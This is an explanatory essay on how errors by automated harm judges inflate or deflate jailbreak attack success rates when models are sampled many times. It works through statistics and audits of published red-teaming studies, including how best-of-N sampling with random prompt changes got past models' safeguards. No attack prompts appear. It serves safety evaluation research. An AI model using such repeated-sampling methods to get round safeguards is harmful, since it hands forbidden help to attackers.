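# Judge error in attack success rates measured over many samples

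## Harm judges and attack success rates over many samples

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a set of harmful requests for which an attacker is counted as having gotten forbidden help from a language model. Researchers use it to argue that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works, or that one attack method is better than the rest. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) argues that ASRs often cannot support such conclusions. One reason is that most large evaluations use an automated judge to decide what counts as a success, and the judge makes mistakes. When the model answers each request hundreds or thousands of times, and a single response labeled "harmful" is enough to count as a success, even a small rate of mistakes can have a large effect on the result.

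### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators start with a list of requests that a safe model should refuse, such as one to write a phishing email. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses 159 requests from HarmBench, one of the public lists. For each request, the evaluators draw N responses from the target model, whose behaviour they want to measure. Some keep the wording of the request fixed, while others, including Hughes and colleagues, make small random changes to the prompt at every attempt.

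The judge then reads the original request and one response, and labels the response harmful or harmless. The judge may be a classifier trained for this task or a general language model with written scoring instructions. "Grader" usually means the model and its instructions together. Some judges return a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluators choose the threshold above which a response counts as harmful. A flagged response is one that the judge labels harmful, whether or not the label is right.

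Finally, the evaluators reduce the N verdicts on each request to a single result. Let K be the number of flagged responses to a request. The request counts as a success for the attacker if K is at least 1, so one flag has the same effect as 900. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this rule as a logical OR over the N verdicts in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. ASR@N is the share of requests with at least one flag among N responses, and ASR@1 is the same share with one response per request.

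ASR@N is the percentage of requests that draw at least one response judged harmful in N attempts. Readers easily mistake it for the percentage of responses judged harmful, which can be very different. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an old and small open-weight model, 100 times each in unchanged wording. Their crudest judge counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. It gave an ASR@100 of 100%, meaning that each request drew at least one response without such a phrase, but some of those responses were incoherent text. A trained classifier gave 80%, and the language model Qwen3-30B, following the published scoring instructions of the StrongREJECT benchmark, gave 50%. With one response per request, all three judges had given 0% for the same model and wording. The judges differ partly in what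 they count as harmful, so the gap between 100% and 50% does not by itself show which judge is wrong.

### Why evaluators sample repeatedly, and why people cannot read it all

A language model normally chooses each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can meet a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. Each request has a harm probability, p, the chance that one response to it is truly harmful, and a single response says very little about p when p is small. If the tries are independent and p stays fixed, the chance of at least one harmful response in N tries is

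1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 1%, Nguyen and colleagues calculate about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

Feng and colleagues point out that a determined attacker can automate thousands of attempts in parallel and needs only one to succeed, whereas ASR@1 describes a user who asks once and gives up. When Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request once to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the ASR was 0.6%. It rose to 78% when they made up to 10,000 attempts per request and randomly changed the prompt. Both the changes and the number of attempts contributed to the increase.

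*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. It also reports many queries for which the probability of a harmful response was below 1% but above zero, including some that were refused on most tries. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tries will probably not turn up in a test of 1,000, yet a widely used model could produce it daily. For the gravest harms, these rare responses are the ones that matter, because a single failure may be a catastrophe.

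ASR@1 cannot replace ASR@N, even for ranking models. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests. Gemma looked safer with one response per request, at 25% against 32%, but less safe with 50 responses, at 73% against 65%. At large N, the success rate depends on how the probability of a harmful response varies across requests, which an average does not show. Chouldechova and colleagues observed this when they made the sampling of two Llama 2 models more random. The average one-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while success over 49 responses rose because the probability of harm went from practically zero to slightly above zero for more requests.

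Sampling at this scale produces far more text than people can read. An evaluation with 159 requests and 10,000 responses to each would yield 1.59 million responses for one target model, which would take one person about thirteen working years to read at a minute per response. Hughes and colleagues had a smaller total because they stopped sampling a request once they had a harmful response. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, writes that the field relies on automated judges because human review is expensive and hard to scale. Any human audit comes afterwards, when people label a sample of the judged responses to find the judge's errors. Hughes and colleagues did more than most evaluators by having people review every output their judge flagged, but they did not have people read the unflagged outputs.

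### Four quantities from one table

Evaluators want to know how often the target model does something harmful, but they have only the judge's verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the judge as a stand-in for an ideal criterion, roughly what an expert would decide when applying the developer's stated policy to the response, and add that this stand-in is often highly imperfect. Measuring its error requires responses that have both the judge's label and a trustworthy human label. The example below uses an invented set of 10,000 such responses.

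| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all responses that are truly harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

Sensitivity (s), also called recall, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. If the judge flags 90 of 100 harmful responses, its sensitivity is 90% and its miss rate, 1 − s, is 10%.

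The false-positive rate (f) is the share of *harmless* responses that the judge flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.

Precision is the share of *flagged* responses that are truly harmful: 90 of 189, or 48%.

So this judge wrongly flags only one harmless response in a hundred, and more than half of its flags are wrong. There is no contradiction, since the 99 false flags are few beside 9,900 harmless responses and many beside 90 correct flags. The judge also overstates how common harm is. It flags 1.89% of responses when 1% are harmful. In general, with b for the base rate,

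share flagged = s × b + f × (1 − b),

a relation that both Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues use for judgements of single responses.

Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor guide when so few responses are harmful. The judge in the table labels 9,891 responses correctly, or 98.9%. A program that labeled every response harmless would score 99% while missing every harmful one.

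### Precision is not the false-positive rate

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each describe the judge's behaviour on one kind of response. Precision mixes them with the base rate:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the judge keeps s = 90% and f = 1% while harm becomes more or less common, its precision swings widely.

| Base rate | Correct flags in 10,000 responses | False flags | Precision |
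|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

Low base rates are realistic for current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it reported 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. With the same judge, a larger share of flags will be false when the target model is safer.

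The effect also appears in real data. Mu ran six judges on two sets of responses with human labels. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the response on each, performed best. In the first set, where people had labelled slightly more than half of 400 responses at least partly successful for the attacker, JADES had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. In the second, with 73 successes among 330 responses, the rate was 3.9%. Yet its precision, calculated from the accuracy and error figures that Mu reports, fell from about 95% to 87%, because real successes were rarer in the second set and there were fewer correct flags relative to false ones. The sets also differ in other ways (the second leaves out plain refusals), but precision alone would wrongly suggest that JADES flagged harmless responses more often in the second set.

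The most common human audit covers only flagged responses, so it naturally yields the share of them that people overturn. This share is 1 − precision, which statisticians call the false discovery rate, but some papers label it a "false positive rate". An appendix by Beyer and colleagues is titled "False positive rates", although its text correctly refers to precision. Two people graded 400 responses that the judge had flagged. Precision was 59% where the target model had given one response and 54% for responses that were the only flagged one in their run, so people overturned 41% and 46% respectively. Neither number is f, the share of all harmless responses that the judge flags. If f were 46%, the judge would flag at least one response to nearly every request within ten tries, but Beyer and colleagues report some ASRs over 50 responses as low as 3%.

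The denominator shows which quantity a paper reports. If the auditors divided by the number of flagged responses, the result describes precision. To get f, they must divide the number of false flags by the number of harmless responses the judge scored, which requires at least a record of how many responses it scored in total.

### An invented evaluation of 100 requests

The following evaluation is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The evaluators send 100 harmful requests to a target model and sample 1,000 responses to each, for a total of 100,000. The judge flags 1,500 of these responses.

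| Number of requests | Flags per request (K) | Flagged responses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 136 | 1,360 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **1,500** |

The judge flagged at least one response for 70 of the 100 requests, so the reported ASR@1,000 is 70%. It flagged 1.5% of all 100,000 responses, which is also the average ASR@1 the evaluators would report if they picked one response per request at random.

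The ASR depends on how the flags are distributed across requests as well as on how many there are. The same 1,500 flags would give a reported ASR@1,000 of 100% if the judge had spread them evenly, 15 to a request, and 2% if they had all fallen on two requests. In the example, ten requests hold 91% of the flags but account for only ten of the seventy successes, while the forty requests with a single flag hold less than 3% of the flags and account for forty successes. If those 40 flags were all mistakes and all the others were correct, the ASR would fall from 70% to 30%. Forty mistakes anywhere among the 1,360 flags on the ten heavily flagged requests would not change it.

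Now suppose that people read all 1,500 flagged responses and overturn half of the flags. Precision is then 50%. The false-positive rate f is 750 divided by the number of harmless responses, which is about 99,250 if the judge missed few harmful ones, so f is roughly 0.76%. The evaluators can't tell from either figure how many of the seventy requests still count as successes. Anywhere from six to seventy of them could keep at least one correct flag, depending on where the 750 overturned flags lie. Nobody in this audit has read the 98,500 unflagged responses, which include all 30,000 responses to the thirty requests that count as failures for the attacker.

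## How judge errors add up as more samples are judged

An attack counts as successful if the judge flags any one response, so a false success becomes more likely with each response judged. Missing one harmful response does not necessarily hide a real success, because the judge may still flag a later one. The final error also depends on whether the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few.

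### False flags on a safe model

Take a request that the target model always handles safely, so that p = 0 and every flag is a mistake. The judge leaves a single harmless response unflagged with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one response makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely, it leaves all N responses unflagged with probability (1 − f)^N. In every other case the request counts as a success for the attacker:

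false success rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate the effect for f = 1% and N = 50. Each request gets 0.5 false flags on average, but some get two or more, so only 39.5% of requests get at least one. An evaluator using this judge would report an ASR@50 of about 40% for a model that never did anything harmful.

| False-positive rate (f) | N = 1 | N = 50 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
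|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The figure 63.2% appears twice because (1 − f)^N is very close to e^(−fN) when f is small, so only the product f × N matters. A judge with a tenth of the false-positive rate can therefore judge ten times as many responses before reaching the same false success rate. Half of the safely handled requests will have a false flag by about N = 0.69/f, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is 69 responses at f = 1%, about 690 at 0.1% and about 6,900 at 0.01%.

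Keeping the false success rate under 5% requires f to be below roughly 0.05/N, which is one mistake in 20,000 harmless responses at N = 1,000 and one in 200,000 at N = 10,000. The best judge in Mu's comparison wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless responses in one of the two sets. At that rate, half of the safely handled requests would have a false flag within 18 responses. The rate in a real evaluation is probably lower, because Mu's set left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up much of what a well-defended model writes. But it would have to be far lower to meet these limits. With 159 requests and 10,000 harmless responses to each, a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would still turn about 100 of the requests into false successes.

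### Adding real harm

Most target models do sometimes give a harmful response. The earlier relation for the share of flagged responses also holds for a single request, with its harm probability p in place of the base rate. The chance that the judge flags any one response to the request, q, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the N responses and verdicts are independent, the request counts as a success with probability

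1 − (1 − q)^N,

and the observed ASR@N is the average of this quantity over the requests.

Suppose every request has p = 0.1%, and the judge has s = 80% and f = 0.1%. Then q is about 0.18%. After 1,000 responses per request, the evaluators would observe an ASR of 83.5%, although the target model has given at least one harmful response to only 63.2% of requests. The judge has flagged a truly harmful response for 55.1% of requests. The remaining 28 points come from requests for which the judge flagged only harmless responses. About 5 of those 28 points are requests that also received a harmful response the judge missed, so the evaluators count them correctly by accident.

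Evaluators who stop sampling a request at its first flag get worse results from the same judge. The first flag is correct with probability s × p/q, here 44%, so only 37% of all requests would end on a correct flag. Some of the other requests would have received a correct flag later if sampling had continued.

Errors also become a larger part of the result as N grows, because the judge flags the easily broken requests early and they cannot raise the ASR again. If the same judge scores responses to 100 requests, 50 with p = 10% and 50 with p = 0, the observed ASR after 50 responses per request is 51.7% and the true ASR is 49.7%. By then the judge has flagged nearly all of the requests that can produce harm. The true ASR can rise only to 50%, but the observed ASR reaches 81.6% at N = 1,000, and nearly all of that 30-point rise comes from false positives. A curve that keeps climbing with N may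 therefore reflect either rare harm that only long sampling uncovers or the judge's false-positive rate, and evaluators cannot tell which from the curve's shape alone.

### Misses that fade and misses that stay

When misses are the judge's only errors, f is zero and q = s × p. If p = 0.1% and s = 80%, the judge misses one in five harmful responses, and at N = 1,000 the evaluators observe an ASR of 55% when the true ASR is 63%. This 8-point gap is close to the largest that such a judge can produce at any N. The gap shrinks with more responses because a request that has produced several harmful responses gives the judge several chances to catch one. A judge with sensitivity s needs 1/s times as many responses as a perfect judge to reach the same ASR, which here means 1,250 instead of 1,000.

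The effect of misses fades with more samples only if the misses are independent. A judge can also reach an average sensitivity of 80% by catching all harm in four requests out of five and none in the fifth, perhaps because the judge's scoring instructions do not describe the kind of harm in the fifth.

| Responses per request (N) | True ASR@N | Judge misses one harmful response in five at random | Judge misses all harm in one request in five |
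|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 55.1% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

At N = 100, the two judges give almost the same results. At N = 10,000, the rate measured by the judge with random misses has reached the true rate, while the blind judge's rate stays at 80% however many responses the evaluators draw.

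Even random misses matter when harmful responses are very rare. If p is one in 100,000, a request will seldom produce more than one harmful response in 1,000 tries, so if the judge misses one, there is rarely another to detect. The true ASR is then 1.0%, and a judge that misses a fifth of harmful responses gives an observed ASR of 0.8%, which is a full fifth too low.

### When false flags fall on a few requests

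The table of false success rates uses the same f for every request. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses on one request in ten and never errs on the rest. The average f is still 0.1%, as in the table's middle row, but the false success rate levels off at 10% because the other nine requests in ten never get a false flag. Using the average f in the formula gives 63% at N = 1,000.

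| How the judge errs (average f = 0.1% in each case) | N = 1 | N = 50 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1% on every request | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| f = 1% on one request in ten, 0 on the rest | 0.1% | 3.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| f = 0.91% on one request in ten, 0.01% on the rest | 0.1% | 4.1% | 18.6% | 66.9% |

Clustering lowers the false success rate because a second false flag on the same request doesn't add another false success. For a given average f, the rate is highest when errors are spread evenly across requests. The formula with the average f therefore gives an upper bound on the false success rate if errors on different samples of the same request are independent. Even without independence, the rate cannot exceed N times the average f, though this bound is looser. With f = 0.1% and N = 10, for example, the rate is at most 1%.

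The third row shows why it is risky to rely on the plateau in the second. It differs only in that the judge errs once in 10,000 times on the "safe" nine-tenths of the requests, and by N = 10,000 those errors raise the false success rate to 67%. An audit of 10,000 harmless responses drawn at random across all requests would turn up about ten false flags in each of the three cases, so the average error rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

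Nguyen and colleagues warn that applying the compounding formula to an average over unlike requests generally gives the wrong answer. Using an average p in the formula can cause just as large an error. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

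When the rates vary smoothly and many requests have rates close to zero, the average follows a different curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern, which is found both in problem solving and in attack success rates under repeated sampling. For any single request, the chance of having had no success falls exponentially with the number of tries. The negative logarithm of the average success rate over the whole set falls much more slowly, as a power of N, because a long tail of requests has very small one-try rates. The same mathematics applies to false successes, so if f has a similar tail, they will also keep appearing over several orders of magnitude of N.

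### What makes errors cluster

The judge reads the same request with each of the N responses, so wording that misleads it once can mislead it every time. The responses also resemble one another. Suppose a model answers every request for a phishing email with a short lesson on recognising phishing. If the judge mistakes the lesson's example phrases for help with the crime, it will flag many of these responses. On another request, the model may always give a one-line refusal, which hardly any judge gets wrong. Vague scoring instructions have a similar effect. If they leave it unclear whether a biased essay counts as harmful, for example, that uncertainty affects every essay the model writes for a given request.

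Data on harm judges are consistent with this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses to 100 HarmBench requests from four target models. Accuracy varied with the request, the category of harm, the target model and how the evaluators had prompted that model. Keeping only the 41 easiest-to-judge requests raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Part of that gain must be luck, because the paper used the same labels to choose the requests and to score the judges. Another judge had already flagged every labelled response, so the data show where judges err on suspicious-looking text but do not give f for harmless responses in general.

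Errors caused by the content of a response also recur when a different judge reads it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that a judge's accuracy fell as low as 17% on responses that all the other judges had labelled wrongly. If the judges had erred independently, it would have stayed at its overall level of slightly more than half. Iyengar found the same pattern in mathematics, where a third of 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

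The most direct measurement of clustering within a request also comes from mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer each of 24,998 prompts eight times, and checked the answers with rule-based programs. The correlation between the errors on two answers to the same prompt was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the program gets either all the answers to a prompt wrong or none. Survey statisticians convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent observations:

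effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

With k = 8 answers and a correlation of ρ = 0.53, the answers give about as much information about the average error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation depended strongly on the form of the answer. It was near zero for answers with a unit written out as text and 0.69 for answers containing square roots.

Xin points out that differences between prompts can produce such a correlation even if errors on any one prompt are independent. This doesn't make the correlation less relevant to ASR@N, because differences in f between requests are what make the simple formula fail. The study fully covers only one small model, and its checking programs are much simpler than a harm judge, so 0.53 doesn't indicate what a safety evaluation would find. But when errors are rare, a much weaker correlation is enough to matter. For the judge that errs on one request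 in ten, ρ is only about 0.009, yet it lowers the false success rate at N = 1,000 from 63% to 10%.

Some features of safety evaluations make judge errors more independent across samples. A language-model judge that samples its verdict at random can flag a borderline response on one reading and pass it on the next, and that part of its error behaves like independent draws. Small random changes to the prompt also make the responses more varied, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that altered prompts can produce distorted text unlike the harmful responses judges were trained on. Every request then has some chance of producing an odd response that triggers a false flag. A realistic judge therefore probably resembles the third row of the table, with a few bad requests and a low but nonzero f on all the others.

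### The same problem in computer programming

Researchers have studied repeated sampling against an imperfect checker most closely in programming. A model writes many attempts at a task, a set of automatic tests called the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the user keeps one that passes. A wrong program that passes corresponds to a harmless response that a judge flags as harmful.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier, and much larger test suites for the same tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine which programs were correct. For each model, they used at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The verifier never rejects a correct program in this set-up, so its only errors are false positives.

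If a user keeps sampling until a program passes, the chance that the program is correct cannot exceed the verifier's precision on that task. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Precision was lower for weaker models, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs failed the full tests, so many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time, even with unlimited attempts.

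Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and penalized each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though the attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to try at all. As the number of attempts grew, precision fell quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

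Precision falls with the number of attempts for the same reason as in the example of 100 requests. Users usually get a correct program early on easy tasks and stop, so long runs happen mostly on hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong. An appendix to the paper models this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The verifier passes every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The share of passing programs that are wrong is then 16% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The false-positive rate stays at 25%, so this rise comes only from the changing mix of tasks.

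The errors were also clustered. Stroebl and colleagues trace the effect largely to tasks with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks. Iyengar later ran 80,403 programs written for harder competition problems and found more extreme clustering, with the false-positive rate of the public tests at zero on most problems and high on a few.

Iyengar also repeated the comparison between models. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests (f) rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models are less trustworthy, because their main comparison concerns precision, the share of passing programs that are correct. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of attempts and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's two rates,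 the precision of the tests is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

The rise in f is the more troublesome finding for safety evaluations, because a false-positive rate measured on one target model may not hold for another. Iyengar found a partial remedy for verifiers that return a score. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, as chance would predict. This remedy doesn't work for tests that only pass or fail a program, because they have no threshold to adjust.

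Another follow-up study, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), compared automatic scoring with manual checking at different numbers of samples. Both measures of accuracy generally rose with N, but the gap between them persisted, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner et al. (2026) prove that accuracy on a given problem depends on how the verifier trades off sensitivity against false positives across all thresholds. They conclude that results with few samples generally cannot predict results with many. Such forecasts can also fail badly for false successes. The three judges with an average f of 0.1% have false success rates within one percentage point of each other at N = 50, but their rates range from 10% to nearly 100% at N = 10,000.

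## What human checks of flagged responses have found

Three groups of researchers have had people read responses that a judge flagged during repeated sampling and overturn the verdicts they thought wrong. People overturned about 1% of the flags for some target models in one group's data and nearly 80% in another's. Two audits that used the same judge reached opposite conclusions about whether false flags are a bigger problem for repeated sampling than for a single response. Much of this variation depends on which responses people read and how the researchers used the labels.

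### Reviewing the first flag on every request

Hughes and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 responses for each text request and up to 7,200 for each image or audio request. GPT-4o judged the responses using HarmBench's scoring instructions. Sampling stopped at the first flagged response that passed a few simple filters for typical errors, so people checked at most one response per request. These reviewers upheld the flag if the response gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

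An appendix lists a "false positive rate" for each target model, ranging from 1% to 43%. The table below shows some of these rates for text alongside the ASR that remained after the human review.

| Target model | "False positive rate" | ASR after review | ASR before review (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 89% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 78% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 50% | 52% |
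| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| Cygnet | 38% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 43% | 52% | 91% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training meant to make a model produce meaningless text when it starts to write something unsafe. Cygnet, a commercial model from Gray Swan, uses them along with other defences. The last column is based on the assumption that the "false positive rate" is the share of flags that people overturned.

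Hughes and colleagues do not define the rate, but it cannot be f, the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. If f were 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, over 99% of its runs would have ended within 100 responses. But the model's confirmed ASR rose from 11% at 100 responses to 50% at 10,000.

That leaves two possible denominators, the flagged responses and the 159 requests. Since people read only the flagged responses, a share of flags is the natural reading. It also fits the Cygnet figures, where eight upheld flags and five overturned ones would give both the 5% and the 38%. The published figures don't rule out a share of requests. The choice hardly matters for the circuit-breaker model, because nearly every run on it ended with a flag under either reading.

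Rare harm lowers precision, but it can't explain the spread in the table. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the circuit-breaker model had almost the same confirmed ASR, yet people overturned 5% of the flags for Gemini and 43% for the circuit-breaker model. A likely cause is the garbled text that circuit breakers produce, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* says may further confuse judges. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, people overturned 3% of the flags when requests were text, 14% when they were audio and 22% when they were images, partly because the model sometimes transcribed the audio or described the picture without answering the request.

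Without the review, the circuit-breaker model would have had an ASR of 91%, level with GPT-4o, and its defence would have looked nearly worthless.

### When a run stops on a false flag

The review also introduced an error that can make the measured success rate too low. If a run stops at the 40th response and a person later overturns the flag, the request counts as a failed attack, even though the other 9,960 responses were never generated and one of them might have succeeded.

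This matters most at large N, because once every run has ended on a flag, more sampling cannot raise the confirmed ASR. It stays at the share of first flags that were correct. Llama 3 8B seems to have reached that point, since 94% of requests were confirmed successes and the other 6% had their flags overturned. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus curves at large N to the reclassified runs, and they warn against reading the plateau as a limit to what the attack can achieve.

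For most of the text models, the possible loss in ASR is small, at most about three percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and six for Llama 3 8B. It is much larger for the circuit-breaker model, where about 39% of requests ended on a flag that people overturned. With all 10,000 responses, that model's ASR could be anywhere from the reviewed figure of 52% to 91%, or higher if the judge missed harmful responses in the runs that never stopped.

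Hughes and colleagues also use the same runs to calculate the ASR at smaller N. They resample each run many times and assign zero chance of success to any request without a confirmed success. A run that stopped on a false flag at its 40th response therefore counts the same as a run of 10,000 harmless responses. The researchers suggest using a better judge and resuming the interrupted runs, but leave open whether these early stops can be prevented without people checking flags during the runs.

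### Four hundred labels and a small correction

Beyer and colleagues kept all 50 responses to each request, so a false flag did not hide the responses after it. In an appendix to the ICLR 2026 version, they ask whether repeated sampling draws out more harm or just gives the judge more chances to err. Based on the 400 human labels described earlier, the judge's precision was 59% for single responses and 54% for responses that were the only flagged one in their run. They chose runs with only one flag because a mistake there makes the whole request count as a false success. If they divided the 400 labels evenly, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the five-point gap could be due to chance.

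The study's judge was a model trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark, which scores harm from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Refusals tended to score below 0.1, harmful answers above 0.5, and answers that went along with the request but were incomplete or irrelevant between about 0.3 and 0.5. These useless answers score just under the threshold, so a small upward error can cause a false flag. Attacks seem to make them more common. The most effective attack in the study mainly reduced refusals, and the answers that replaced the refusals were no more likely to be harmful than before.

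Beyer and colleagues then corrected their ASRs for false flags. They multiplied ASR@1 by the precision for single responses. For ASR@50 they estimated the chance that at least one of the flags on a request was right. Averaged over their 20 combinations of target model and attack method, the results are:

| | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| ASR@50 | 39.7% | 38.2% |

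No ASR@50 fell by more than three points, and one of the highest fell from 96% to 95%. By this calculation, false flags distort single-response success rates more than ASR@50, because most requests that counted as successes at N = 50 had several flagged responses.

However, the corrected ASR@1 values don't match the stated precision of 59%. At that precision, an ASR@1 of 61% should fall to 36% and one of 71% should fall to 42%, but the paper gives 48% and 57%. Allowing for rounding, a precision between 79% and 80% reproduces all the values except an obvious misprint (0.9 where 0.09 must be meant). Either the stated precision or the table is wrong, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which. If 59% is right, the average corrected ASR@1 would be about 10%, making the advantage of repeated sampling even larger. The table also has an error in one ASR@50, which rises from 3% to 4% even though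 the correction can only remove successes.

The corrected ASR@50 is open to more serious doubt. Suppose a request has five flagged responses, and each flag has a 54% chance of being right. If the judge errs independently on each response, the chance that at least one flag is right is 98%, so the correction removes almost nothing. But if all five responses contain the same misleading passage, the flags are right or wrong together, and the chance stays at 54%. Beyer and colleagues call their corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they ignore harmful responses that the judge missed. The figures are a lower bound only if false flags do not cluster on particular requests, and the evidence on judge errors suggests that they do.

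They also applied the same precision for single responses to all four target models, including the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. Hughes and colleagues overturned 43% of that model's flags, compared with 6% for the ordinary version. A pooled precision probably corrects too little for such a model and too much for others. A later audit, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), also found that correcting for false flags lowered the ASR most for a circuit-breaker model. Part of that drop may reflect how well the model resists attacks. A resistant model tends to collect fewer flags per request, so each success depends more on a single verdict.

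### An audit of 6,642 flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses far more labels. The responses came from four target models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B) under five attack methods, which included repeating the request unchanged and sampling repeatedly with small random changes to the prompt. The StrongREJECT judge scored every response, again with a threshold of 0.5, and people labelled only the ones it flagged.

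The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers checked 90 of their assignments and agreed with them about whether a response was harmful in 95% of those. Labellers rated the model's willingness to help from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Instructions that would fail in practice, or malicious code that would not run, could therefore still count as harmful.

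The paper's summary of the labels almost certainly has two percentages swapped. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and 5,205 is 78%. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls with each step from level 1 to level 5. Levels 1 and 2, the harmless ones, must then hold at least two-fifths of the total, which rules out a harmless share of 22% but is consistent with 78%. However, the paper also calls the split "relatively balanced", which does not describe 78% and 22% well.

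If the counts are right, people overturned nearly four in five of the judge's flags. That share depends on how many responses the researchers chose to label from each source, so it is not the judge's precision in any natural evaluation. They chose at least 105 responses for every combination of target model and attack method.

### What "near chance" describes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges, Aegis-Guard, LlamaGuard-3, JailJudge and a classifier from HarmBench, on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half were harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper's main finding is that the judges did little better than that on average. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

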